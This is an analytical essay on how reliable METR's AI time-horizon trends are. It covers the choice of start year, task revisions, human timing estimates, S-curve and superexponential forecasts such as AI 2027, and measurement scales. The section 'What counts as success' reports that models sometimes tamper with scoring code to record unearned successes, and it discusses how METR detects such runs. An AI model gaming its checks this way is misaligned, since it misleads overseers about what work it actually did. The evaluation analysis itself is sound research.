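| Since 2024, new tasks | 88.6 days | 278 hours |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | about 161 hours |

With the new tasks, moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 makes the one-year forecast almost five times as long. The two-year forecast grows even more, from 210 hours (about five working weeks) to more than 4,800 hours (more than two working years).

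There are reasonable arguments for both starting years. Starting earlier averages out the errors in individual measurements but includes models built with methods that companies no longer use. Starting later limits the data to current methods but makes the slope much less certain. If models come out at a steady rate and each measurement has the same random error, the uncertainty of the slope is proportional to 1/T^1.5, where T is the length of the period, so the slope of a two-year trend is about six and a half times as uncertain as that of a seven-year trend.

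METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. The interval reflects how the result might change with different tasks and repeated runs, but not the choice of starting year or the small number of models. Only 11 of the models that METR tested on the new tasks set a record when they came out, and the trend since 2024 uses fewer.

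In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The trend steepened over this period, with the horizon doubling about every 6.3 months between the first two models and about every 3.4 months between the last two.

Analysts can get different growth rates from the same data. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the January results as growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's doubling time of 88.6 days amounts to about seventeenfold growth a year.

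### Choosing a break after seeing the data

Analysts who split a trend into a slow part and a fast part usually already know where the fast part begins, which makes it easy to find a change that isn't real. Suppose the growth rate never changed and an analyst tests ten possible dates for a break, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Tests on the same series overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

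We can check METR's speed-up without choosing a date when it began. If GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes had doubled every 196.5 days, the long-run average, the best model in February 2026 would have had a horizon of about two and a half hours. METR's interval for that model, Claude Opus 4.6, is 5 to 66 hours. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was 6.9 minutes, the top of its interval, the same doubling time gives only 4.8 hours. Growth since GPT-4 has therefore very probably been faster than the long-run average, at least on METR's tasks.

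Epoch AI found a similar change in the ECI. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the horizon would double every seven and a half months at the earlier rate and every four months at the later one. These doubling times are very close to METR's old and new figures.

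The match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Naam explains that the rule of thumb comes from the models in METR's sample, so converting the ECI with it should give roughly METR's growth rate. But the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, so a few odd tasks in METR's collection are unlikely to be the only cause of the speed-up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four measures. The exception is WeirdML V2, a test on which models have no access to outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

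Epoch AI's later trend line starts in September 2024, when the first reasoning model was released. This start date is easier to defend because it is based on an event outside the scores. Reasoning models can't explain the April date, which is five months earlier. Something else may also have sped up progress, but scores from a handful of record-setting models probably can't date a change to within a few months.

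New data protect better against false breaks, since nobody can choose a date to suit results that don't exist yet. The ECI now includes eight months of scores that Epoch AI lacked when it first reported the speed-up. If growth had dropped back to 8 points a year in January 2026, the average since September 2024 would be a little under 13 points a year. Epoch AI's figure of 14 fits the faster rate better, but the difference is small, and a few more quarters of data would make the answer much clearer.

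The trend may have broken again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about a more recent speed-up inside Anthropic, which Naam reports as a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of the company's internal index after October 2025. Outsiders can't test that date because of Anthropic's redactions.

### The choice of tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 changed the estimated growth rate without any change in the AI systems. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

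The trend line became steeper because estimated horizons fell for early models and rose for later ones. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the collection without rigid rules for selecting tasks.

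The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 195.8 days with the old tasks and 196.5 with the new. This close match is less reassuring than it looks because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines use the same old results for their first three points.

METR had good reasons for the changes. It mostly altered or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, that models could easily cheat on, or that the program scored wrongly. It also increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old set. The times for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring current models, are therefore mostly estimates.

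METR also switched to new testing software at the same time, but this had much less effect. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 and 5 minutes respectively, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119.

By early 2026 even the enlarged collection was too easy. Lee reports that its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of them. To find a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. When there are too few failures, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest task, and the crossing point depends largely on the curve's shape. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are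 unreliable with these tasks.

Small technical errors also matter more at this end of the scale. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve away from extreme shapes. The correction shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 12 hours. The growth rate changed much less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and a two-year trend with a doubling every 88.6 days contains more than eight doublings. If only the last model's horizon fell by 20%, the doubling time between the first and last points would rise from 88.6 days to about 92.

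METR added harder tasks for the November 2026 estimate, including more open-ended ones and ones that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Long tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off for each attempt.

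The November doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is longer than the 88.6 days METR reported in January. This difference isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the previous change of tasks alone shifted the doubling time by about as much (20 to 35 days), and the two estimates also use different models.

### What counts as success

A model can sometimes get an automatic scoring program to record a success without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring code. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such cases, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

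How METR counted runs in which a model cheated made little difference while such runs were rare. But for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted them. METR didn't consider the figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

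The estimated horizon is lowest when cheating runs count as failures, highest when they count as successes, and in between when they are left out. Counting them as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know what work the model will deliver, since a faked result is no use to them. But it can underestimate what the model is able to do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out can also bias the estimate, because models may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest, and dropping those would inflate the estimate.

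How cheating is counted affects the estimated growth rate if newer models cheat more often. If every model cheated equally often, any consistent rule would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. From o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the doubling time is 4.4 months with the lowest of Sol's three horizons, 2.7 months with the middle one and at most 2.1 months with the highest. Two models are too few to estimate a trend, but the choice of horizon also changes the slope of a line through many models when the uncertain ones are all at its recent end.

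Another weakness of the two higher horizons is that 71 and 270 hours are both far beyond METR's longest tasks, which were 30 hours long. These estimates extend the fitted curve past the tested range, so they are already extrapolations before anyone uses them to predict a future model.

### How well METR knows the human times

Critics have focused more on the people METR timed. Nathan Witkin objects in Transformer that METR based its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long for experts at work, because its contractors lack the background on each task that someone on the job would have.

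If the task times are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, so the objection is much stronger against a claim such as "this model can do 12-hour tasks" than against a growth rate. Errors in the times would distort the growth rate only if that factor differed between short and long tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact. The reanalysis accounted for the small number of attempts, the people who failed, and the tasks nobody completed, for which METR had to estimate a time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

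The horizons themselves moved much more. Their intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who fail at a task would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is for a typical professional. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

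This is a pseudonymous forum post from 29 November 2026, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so it deserves checking before anyone relies on the exact percentages. The code is public, so others can check it. The main result is also what we would expect mathematically, because the best horizon has grown from about 3.5 minutes to many hours since 2023, and errors of a factor of two in individual tasks are small compared with that growth.

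ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and METR's public data can't rule this out. If so, the times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. For example, if people as skilled as those who did the short tasks would have needed twice as long on the longest ones, the correction would add one doubling to the six and a half that METR measured between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). The doubling time since 2023 would fall from 131 days to about 113.

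One reason to take this possibility seriously is that METR says the people who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted its machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. If software tasks are more common among short tasks than long ones, or the reverse, then skill also varies with task length. The error could go in either direction, and METR could settle the question by releasing more data about who attempted which task.

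Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, the same increase in length wouldn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Much of the growth from GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, to o1 was within this range, where longer tasks are barely harder. The later growth, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, was in a range where longer tasks are harder. The acceleration after 2024 would therefore look larger if we measured progress by difficulty instead of hours.

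### Which uncertainties matter for which forecasts

In all of METR's published trends, and in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the time horizon at least tripled each year. This is the best-supported part of the estimate. The speed-up since about 2024 is also well supported for programming and mathematics, because it appears both in METR's results and in most of the measures that Epoch AI examined. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Estimates of the recent doubling time run from about three months to a little over four, which means growth of between about sevenfold and seventeenfold a year.

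The horizon of any particular recent model is the least certain part. Predicting the horizon on a given date requires both a starting level and a growth rate. An error in the level multiplies every forecast by the same factor, while an error in the rate compounds. From the same starting level, forecasts using doubling times of 88.6 and 196.5 days differ by a factor of about 2 after six months, 5 after one year and 23 after two.

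Human times are uncertain by a factor of 2.3 in each direction, which makes the highest forecast about five times the lowest. Forecasts that start the trend in different years take about 13 months to differ by that much, and two years to match the 24-fold range that comes from the treatment of cheating. For a forecast of next year's time horizon, agreeing on how to count cheating would therefore help more than agreeing on when the trend began. A forecast for 2030 depends mostly on the growth rate.

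## Can the data show whether growth will continue, flatten or speed up?

A forecast for 2030 also depends on whether today's growth rate will last. METR's trend line assumes it will. Some critics expect the line to flatten into an S-curve, and some forecasters expect it to steepen. They all use the same few dozen measurements, which fit all three expectations fairly well because the curves stay close together for a long time and then separate quickly. Results from 2026 have ruled out some particular curves but none of the three general shapes.

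### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Another way to write the S-curve is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and r is the initial growth rate. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is nearly

h(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K × e^(−r t₀)) × e^(rt)

This is an ordinary exponential. We can estimate r and the value of the bracket from early data, but not K and t₀ separately, because they appear only inside the bracket and endless combinations of them give the same value. Suppose the doubling time is four months. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours will then look the same at first as one with a ceiling of 800 hours that bends 12 months later. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because we can't identify the true ceiling from the data.

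With perfect measurements, we could tell the curves apart a little earlier. At a tenth of its ceiling, an S-curve is 10% below the exponential it started on, and at the inflection point it is 50% below. But METR's measurements are much too noisy to detect these gaps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is so wide that a single measurement like this couldn't reveal an inflection even while it was happening.

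The gap then widens. The exponential is three times as high as the S-curve one doubling time after the inflection, five times as high after two, and nine times as high after three. If the doubling time is four months, a forecaster relying on a noisy measurement of one model might have to wait eight months to a year after the inflection to be sure of it. Measuring several models shortens the wait, but forecasters can't detect a plateau from the horizons before it has begun to form.

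METR objects that S-curves fitted to early data give unstable estimates of the ceiling, which is a consequence of the identification problem. This is a good reason to distrust any such estimate, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high or that there isn't one. The lack of a visible slowdown doesn't show this either, because growth wouldn't visibly slow on the early part of an S-curve.

### An S-curve that bends in June 2025

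In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania claimed that growth had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a single S-curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They contrasted this with the S-curve fit in METR's 2025 paper, which had put it far in the future. METR's data stopped in March 2025, so eight more months of results had helped to move the inflection point into the recent past.

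We can estimate the ceiling of their curve, since an S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists METR's horizons for three record-setting models: 92 minutes for o3 (April 2025), 110 minutes for Grok 4 (July) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August). These figures put the curve at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling would be about 200 minutes.

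Ge and colleagues say that recent progress clearly lies on the middle part of the S-curve, which is nearly a straight line. But the horizon grew by half in the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5. At that rate it doubles every six and a half months, about the same as METR's long-run rate. With the horizon measured in minutes, a straight line and an exponential fit the results from those months about equally well, as they would for any short stretch of an exponential.

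### What the error figures mean

Ge and colleagues support their S-curve by comparing its errors with those of METR's exponential. For each of the 15 models, they squared the difference between the horizon on the curve and the horizon METR had measured, then averaged the squares. The average was 27.37 for the S-curve and 339.93 for the exponential. The horizons are evidently in minutes, so the square roots give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The S-curve looks much better, but the comparison favours it in several ways.

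An S-curve has three adjustable parameters (the ceiling, the inflection date and the initial growth rate), while an exponential has two. An S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential. So if both curves are fitted by minimizing the same error, the S-curve can't fit the data noticeably worse, even when the true growth is exponential.

The comparison is also in-sample, meaning the errors are measured on the same 15 models used to fit the curves. A curve with more parameters can fit chance variation in the data that won't recur in the next model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had too few models to do otherwise.

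Measuring errors in minutes causes the largest distortion. The S-curve is fitted to minimize squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR's exponential is fitted to minimize squared errors in the horizon's logarithm, so Ge and colleagues compared the two by a measure that only the S-curve was fitted to minimize. The choice of measure also largely determines which AI models affect the comparison. The table uses Lee's rounded horizons for four models and supposes a curve is 20% too low for each.

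| Model | Horizon | Error in minutes | Squared error | Share of total | Share using logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.1 | 0.01 | under 0.01% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.05% | 25% |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 8 | 64 | 4.7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 36 | 1,296 | 95.2% | 25% |

When a curve's error is measured in minutes, GPT-5 counts for about twenty times as much as the other three models together. Being off by a factor of two on GPT-4 adds less error than being off by five minutes on GPT-5. The single S-curve therefore mostly describes the last few models before November 2025, and the five years before that hardly affect it. If the error were measured in logarithms instead, being off by 20% would count the same for every model.

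Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is proportional to the length of the horizon. A 30-second horizon might be wrong by some seconds and a 12-hour horizon by many hours. Minimizing squared errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. A forecaster who thinks methods from before 2024 are irrelevant could still defend giving more weight to recent models, but starting the trend later would be a more open way to do it.

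Another of the paper's results shows how misleading the error figures can be. Ge and colleagues also tried an exponential with an extra term for reasoning models. When that term is nearly zero, the curve becomes METR's exponential, so the best version must fit at least as well. But its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times METR's. This was possible because they chose its parameters to predict success on individual tasks, not to minimize errors in minutes. They call comparisons between curves fitted in such different ways "not fair."

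### The single S-curve fails

New models soon passed the estimated ceiling of about three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last of the 15 models and had a horizon of about five hours. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the preprint appeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, about two weeks after the preprint, and Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, in May.

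Part of this increase comes from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than a third of the figure for Mythos Preview. The curve failed within months, and Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks it first in a list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early.

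Ge and colleagues had hedged somewhat, saying that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. Early 2026 results also exceeded METR's original trend. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes would have given the best model in February 2026 a horizon of about 4 hours, or 6.4 hours after allowing for the new tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The forecasts were indeed fragile, but they were too low, whereas Ge and colleagues had warned that they could be too high.

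### Two S-curves multiplied together

Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for expecting a plateau. It divides a model's ability into a base part, which comes from the amount of data and the size of the model, and a reasoning part, which comes from training the model to work through problems step by step. The horizon is

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and the base and reasoning parts each follow an S-curve over time. For models without reasoning, the last factor is 1. The best fit puts the inflection of the base part at 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models came out, and that of the reasoning part at 6 June 2026.

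In this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth until the cost became prohibitive. Gains from reasoning then kept the overall trend looking exponential. Those gains will level off too, and growth will end unless researchers find something equally powerful.

The argument depends on the gains from different technologies multiplying together. Suppose three technologies each double an AI system's horizon every year until they level off. The horizon grows eightfold a year while all three are improving, fourfold after the first levels off, twofold after the second, and not at all after the third. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. To keep growth at eightfold a year, researchers would need to start a new technology each time an old one stopped improving.

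In such a plain product, percentage growth can slow down but never speed up, so the theorem can't explain why the time horizon began to grow faster around 2024. The fitted model can, because of the 1 in its last factor. That factor stays close to 1 while reasoning is weak and rises quickly when reasoning begins to matter. This flexibility makes the fitted model more realistic, but the model has six parameters for 15 AI models, not counting those that describe how success falls with task length. Its error in minutes is 203.69, much higher than the single S-curve's.

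The two-part model was harder to test than the single S-curve because its projections stay close to METR's original exponential trend until about 3 July 2026. Under this model, the horizon should fall clearly below that trend only after that date.

The two-curve model's ceiling can't be much higher than current horizons. METR's seven-month trend, starting from GPT-5, reaches about 6 hours in early June 2026. By then the reasoning curve is at half its final height and the base curve is past half, so their product can grow less than fourfold, which puts the ceiling under 25 hours. If the base curve had almost levelled off by June, the ceiling would be nearer 12 hours. Allowing for METR's new tasks, these figures become about 38 and 19 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" in the spring is consistent with the higher ceiling but well above the two-curve model's projection for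 that time.

METR's new results from November provide a better test of whether growth slowed after June. According to Newsroom America, they show some capabilities still improving exponentially, and METR's estimated doubling time is 3.6 months. This is evidence against a plateau, but an average over several years could hide a recent one. If the horizon had doubled every 3.1 months from January 2024 to June 2026 and then stopped growing, the average up to November would still be one doubling every 3.6 months. Testing for a recent plateau requires measuring the newest models separately, on tasks hard enough for them.

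The strongest evidence about those months comes from inside Anthropic, where METR worked from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's internal index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. If progress had levelled off in June, adding those models should have lowered the estimate.

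METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study. The index covers only one company's models, and only work that is easy to check. A speed-up that grows when newer models are added is still hard to reconcile with a reasoning curve that began to flatten in June.

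The dates in the two-part model are therefore probably wrong, but the idea behind it could still be right. A version with the second inflection moved to 2027, or with a third S-curve for a newer training method, could fit all the data so far. But each such change would make the model less useful as a forecast, because a predicted plateau can't be tested if its date keeps being postponed. Ge and colleagues wrote that the main question is whether there will be another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that it can be answered only with knowledge of the field.

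The paper later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a type of article that argues for a view. The preprint's title presented exponential growth in capabilities as an open question and offered "a competing hypothesis." The new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), states the conclusion as a fact. The abstract still reports that an S-curve fitted to METR's "current data" has already passed its inflection point. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them. The call for evaluation is sound, and a few months of new data could settle whether the single S-curve forecast is right.

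### One jump or a lasting speed-up?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems) notes that someone who looks only at released models can read the results since October 2025 as a single jump at Mythos, with growth at the old rate before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this reading out.

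Forecasts depend heavily on whether a recent jump was a one-time gain or the start of faster growth. Suppose the horizon used to double every four months but has doubled four times in the last eight months, when the old rate would have given only two doublings. Growth may now be twice as fast, or a single improvement may have added two extra doublings without changing the growth rate. Both explanations fit today's horizon, but over the next year the first gives six more doublings and the second gives three, so the forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

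We could distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting speed-up by looking at later models, because a lasting speed-up would keep widening the gap with the old trend. Anthropic's unreleased models are useful for this, but they are few and the underlying data aren't public. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more exceptional than it is. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading models, which a company can do only once.

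### When each doubling is faster than the last

Other forecasters expect growth to keep speeding up rather than plateau. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. The forecast behind it extended METR's time horizons and gave a large weight to a superexponential trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

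If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on. The total time for all of them is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. The number of doublings after t months is ln(1 − t/40) / ln(0.9). The table compares this with an exponential that doubles every 4 months.

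| Months from the start | Doublings, exponential | Doublings, each 10% faster | Ratio of the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 6 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 9 | 21.9 | about 7,400 |

After a year the two horizons differ by only 30%, which is less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. The S-curve has the same identification problem. Early data determine the current growth rate but only weakly constrain how quickly the doubling time is shrinking, and the forecast depends mostly on that.

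In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long criticism of the forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main objections was that a curve of this form forces an early date, almost regardless of how capable AI systems are now. In the worked example, the superexponential takes about 22 months to go from a horizon of 12 hours to tasks that fill a working year (2,000 hours). Starting from one second, a horizon 43,200 times shorter, it takes about 36 months, little more than a year longer. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, the same change in starting horizon would lengthen the wait from 30 months to 91.

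This is a strong objection to using such a curve without independent support for the 10%. The time until the horizon becomes infinite is the length of the first doubling divided by the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last, so using 5% instead of 10% changes the 40 months to 80. A forecaster who chooses the percentage by judgement has largely chosen the date too.

We can't yet estimate the missing percentage reliably from METR's data. If we fit the same kind of curve to Lee's figures for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite in March 2027. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the reduction is 9% and the date is August 2029. If it was 66 hours, the top of the interval, the reduction is 21% and the date is June 2026, which has already passed. Three models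 are too few for a serious forecast, but the example shows how much the date can depend on one uncertain measurement. METR's complaint about unstable ceilings therefore also applies to predictions of when the horizon becomes infinite.

The AI Futures Project accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the general shape of the curve. One reason it gave is that an AI system able to match skilled people on tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Another is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Learning to work for two days instead of one might be hard, while someone who can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

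The first argument is good, but it doesn't help us predict when the curve will bend. It is consistent with horizons doubling at a constant rate until 2040 and shooting up the following year. The second argument depends on a claim about difficulty that we can partly check. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Fithian and Drew Nguyen estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty rises by about the same amount with each doubling of task length. So there is little sign so far that doublings become easier beyond 30 minutes. But the argument is mainly about tasks of weeks and months, which METR's data don't cover.

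In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model, in which the time horizon depends on computing power and research progress instead of the date. Users can set how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. The new model forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mostly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The revision addressed much of the objection to a curve that runs to infinity on a fixed schedule, but the rate at which doublings get easier is still a matter of judgement.

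### How the AI 2027 curve has done

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread read the original curve as predicting a 4-hour horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of that year. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes. The commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, since no model was likely to do eight times better within months. Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted, although METR's new tasks account for some of the rise.

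The gap has since widened. According to Naam, the chart showed AI systems completing, by November 2026, tasks that take people months and, by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, the best 80% horizon in November would have been under 20 hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's internal index that the most capable available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week.

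Todd's figure is less independent than it looks, because he has to assume a relationship between index points and hours. The usual rule of thumb is that each doubling of the time horizon takes five ECI points, however long the horizon already is. If extending the horizon gets easier as tasks get longer, later doublings will take fewer points and the conversion will understate the horizon. A forecaster who believes in superexponential growth could fairly reject the estimate for this reason. But a gap as large as that between a week and several months is much harder to explain this way, and the curve drawn in 2025 now looks too steep.

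Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo has nevertheless returned to his original date of 2027. Mowshowitz says that METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic puts AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Progress can therefore look behind the scenario's schedule when measured by task length but ahead of it when measured by the pace of research, and forecasters have to decide which measure better reflects what AI systems can do.

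## Does a growth rate measured on tests describe growth in real ability?

METR's trend could continue as forecasters expect and still be a poor guide to what AI systems can do outside its tests. Hours of human work are one possible scale for ability, and the same progress can have a different growth rate on another scale. METR's tasks are also tidier than most of the work people do. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their AI systems succeed at tasks their employees give them, so we can compare the tests with something closer to ordinary work.

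### The same progress on different scales

If five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, a rise of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles three times a year, which is eightfold growth. The table shows three imaginary models released a year apart.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 130 | 145 | 160 | 15 points a year |
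| Horizon in hours | 1 | 8 | 64 | doubles every 4 months |
| Square of the horizon | 1 | 64 | 4,096 | doubles every 2 months |
| Square root of the horizon | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | doubles every 8 months |

All four scales put the models in the same order. If we know only that each model is better than the one before, we have no reason to prefer one scale to another. Seismologists can check the magnitude of an earthquake against the energy it released, but nobody has found a similar quantity that would settle how much more able one AI system is than another.

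The claim that AI ability is growing exponentially has no definite meaning until someone names a scale. Eightfold growth in a year on METR's scale doesn't mean that next year's model will be eight times as intelligent or useful.

But changing the scale doesn't always change the forecast. An analyst who squares the horizon gets a doubling time of two months, and one who takes its square root gets eight months. Both still expect the next model to have a horizon of 512 hours, as does someone who forecasts by adding another 15 points to the ECI score.

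The forecast changes only if the analyst assumes a different kind of steady progress. The horizon rose by 56 hours in the second year, so anyone who expects the same rise again will forecast 120 hours. But it rose by only 7 hours in the first year, which counts against that assumption. METR's real data also count against a straight line. Past results can therefore give us a reason to extend the trend on one scale rather than another.

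The conversion between points and hours is also uncertain. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4 months if a doubling takes five points, but every 3.2 months if it takes four and every 4.8 months if it takes six. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, the horizon would double every 3.7 months.

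Hours still have practical advantages over points. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon ace each new test, and that scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. Human time puts every task on one scale, so METR could compare GPT-2, which barely managed a coherent paragraph, with models that write complex programs. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so a forecast in hours is easier to connect with jobs and costs. Users would notice if a model with an 8-hour horizon kept failing at 8-hour jobs, but they couldn't check an ECI score of 160 in the same way.

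Ability could also be measured in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes METR's "expenditure horizon," the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on an already very fast entry. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

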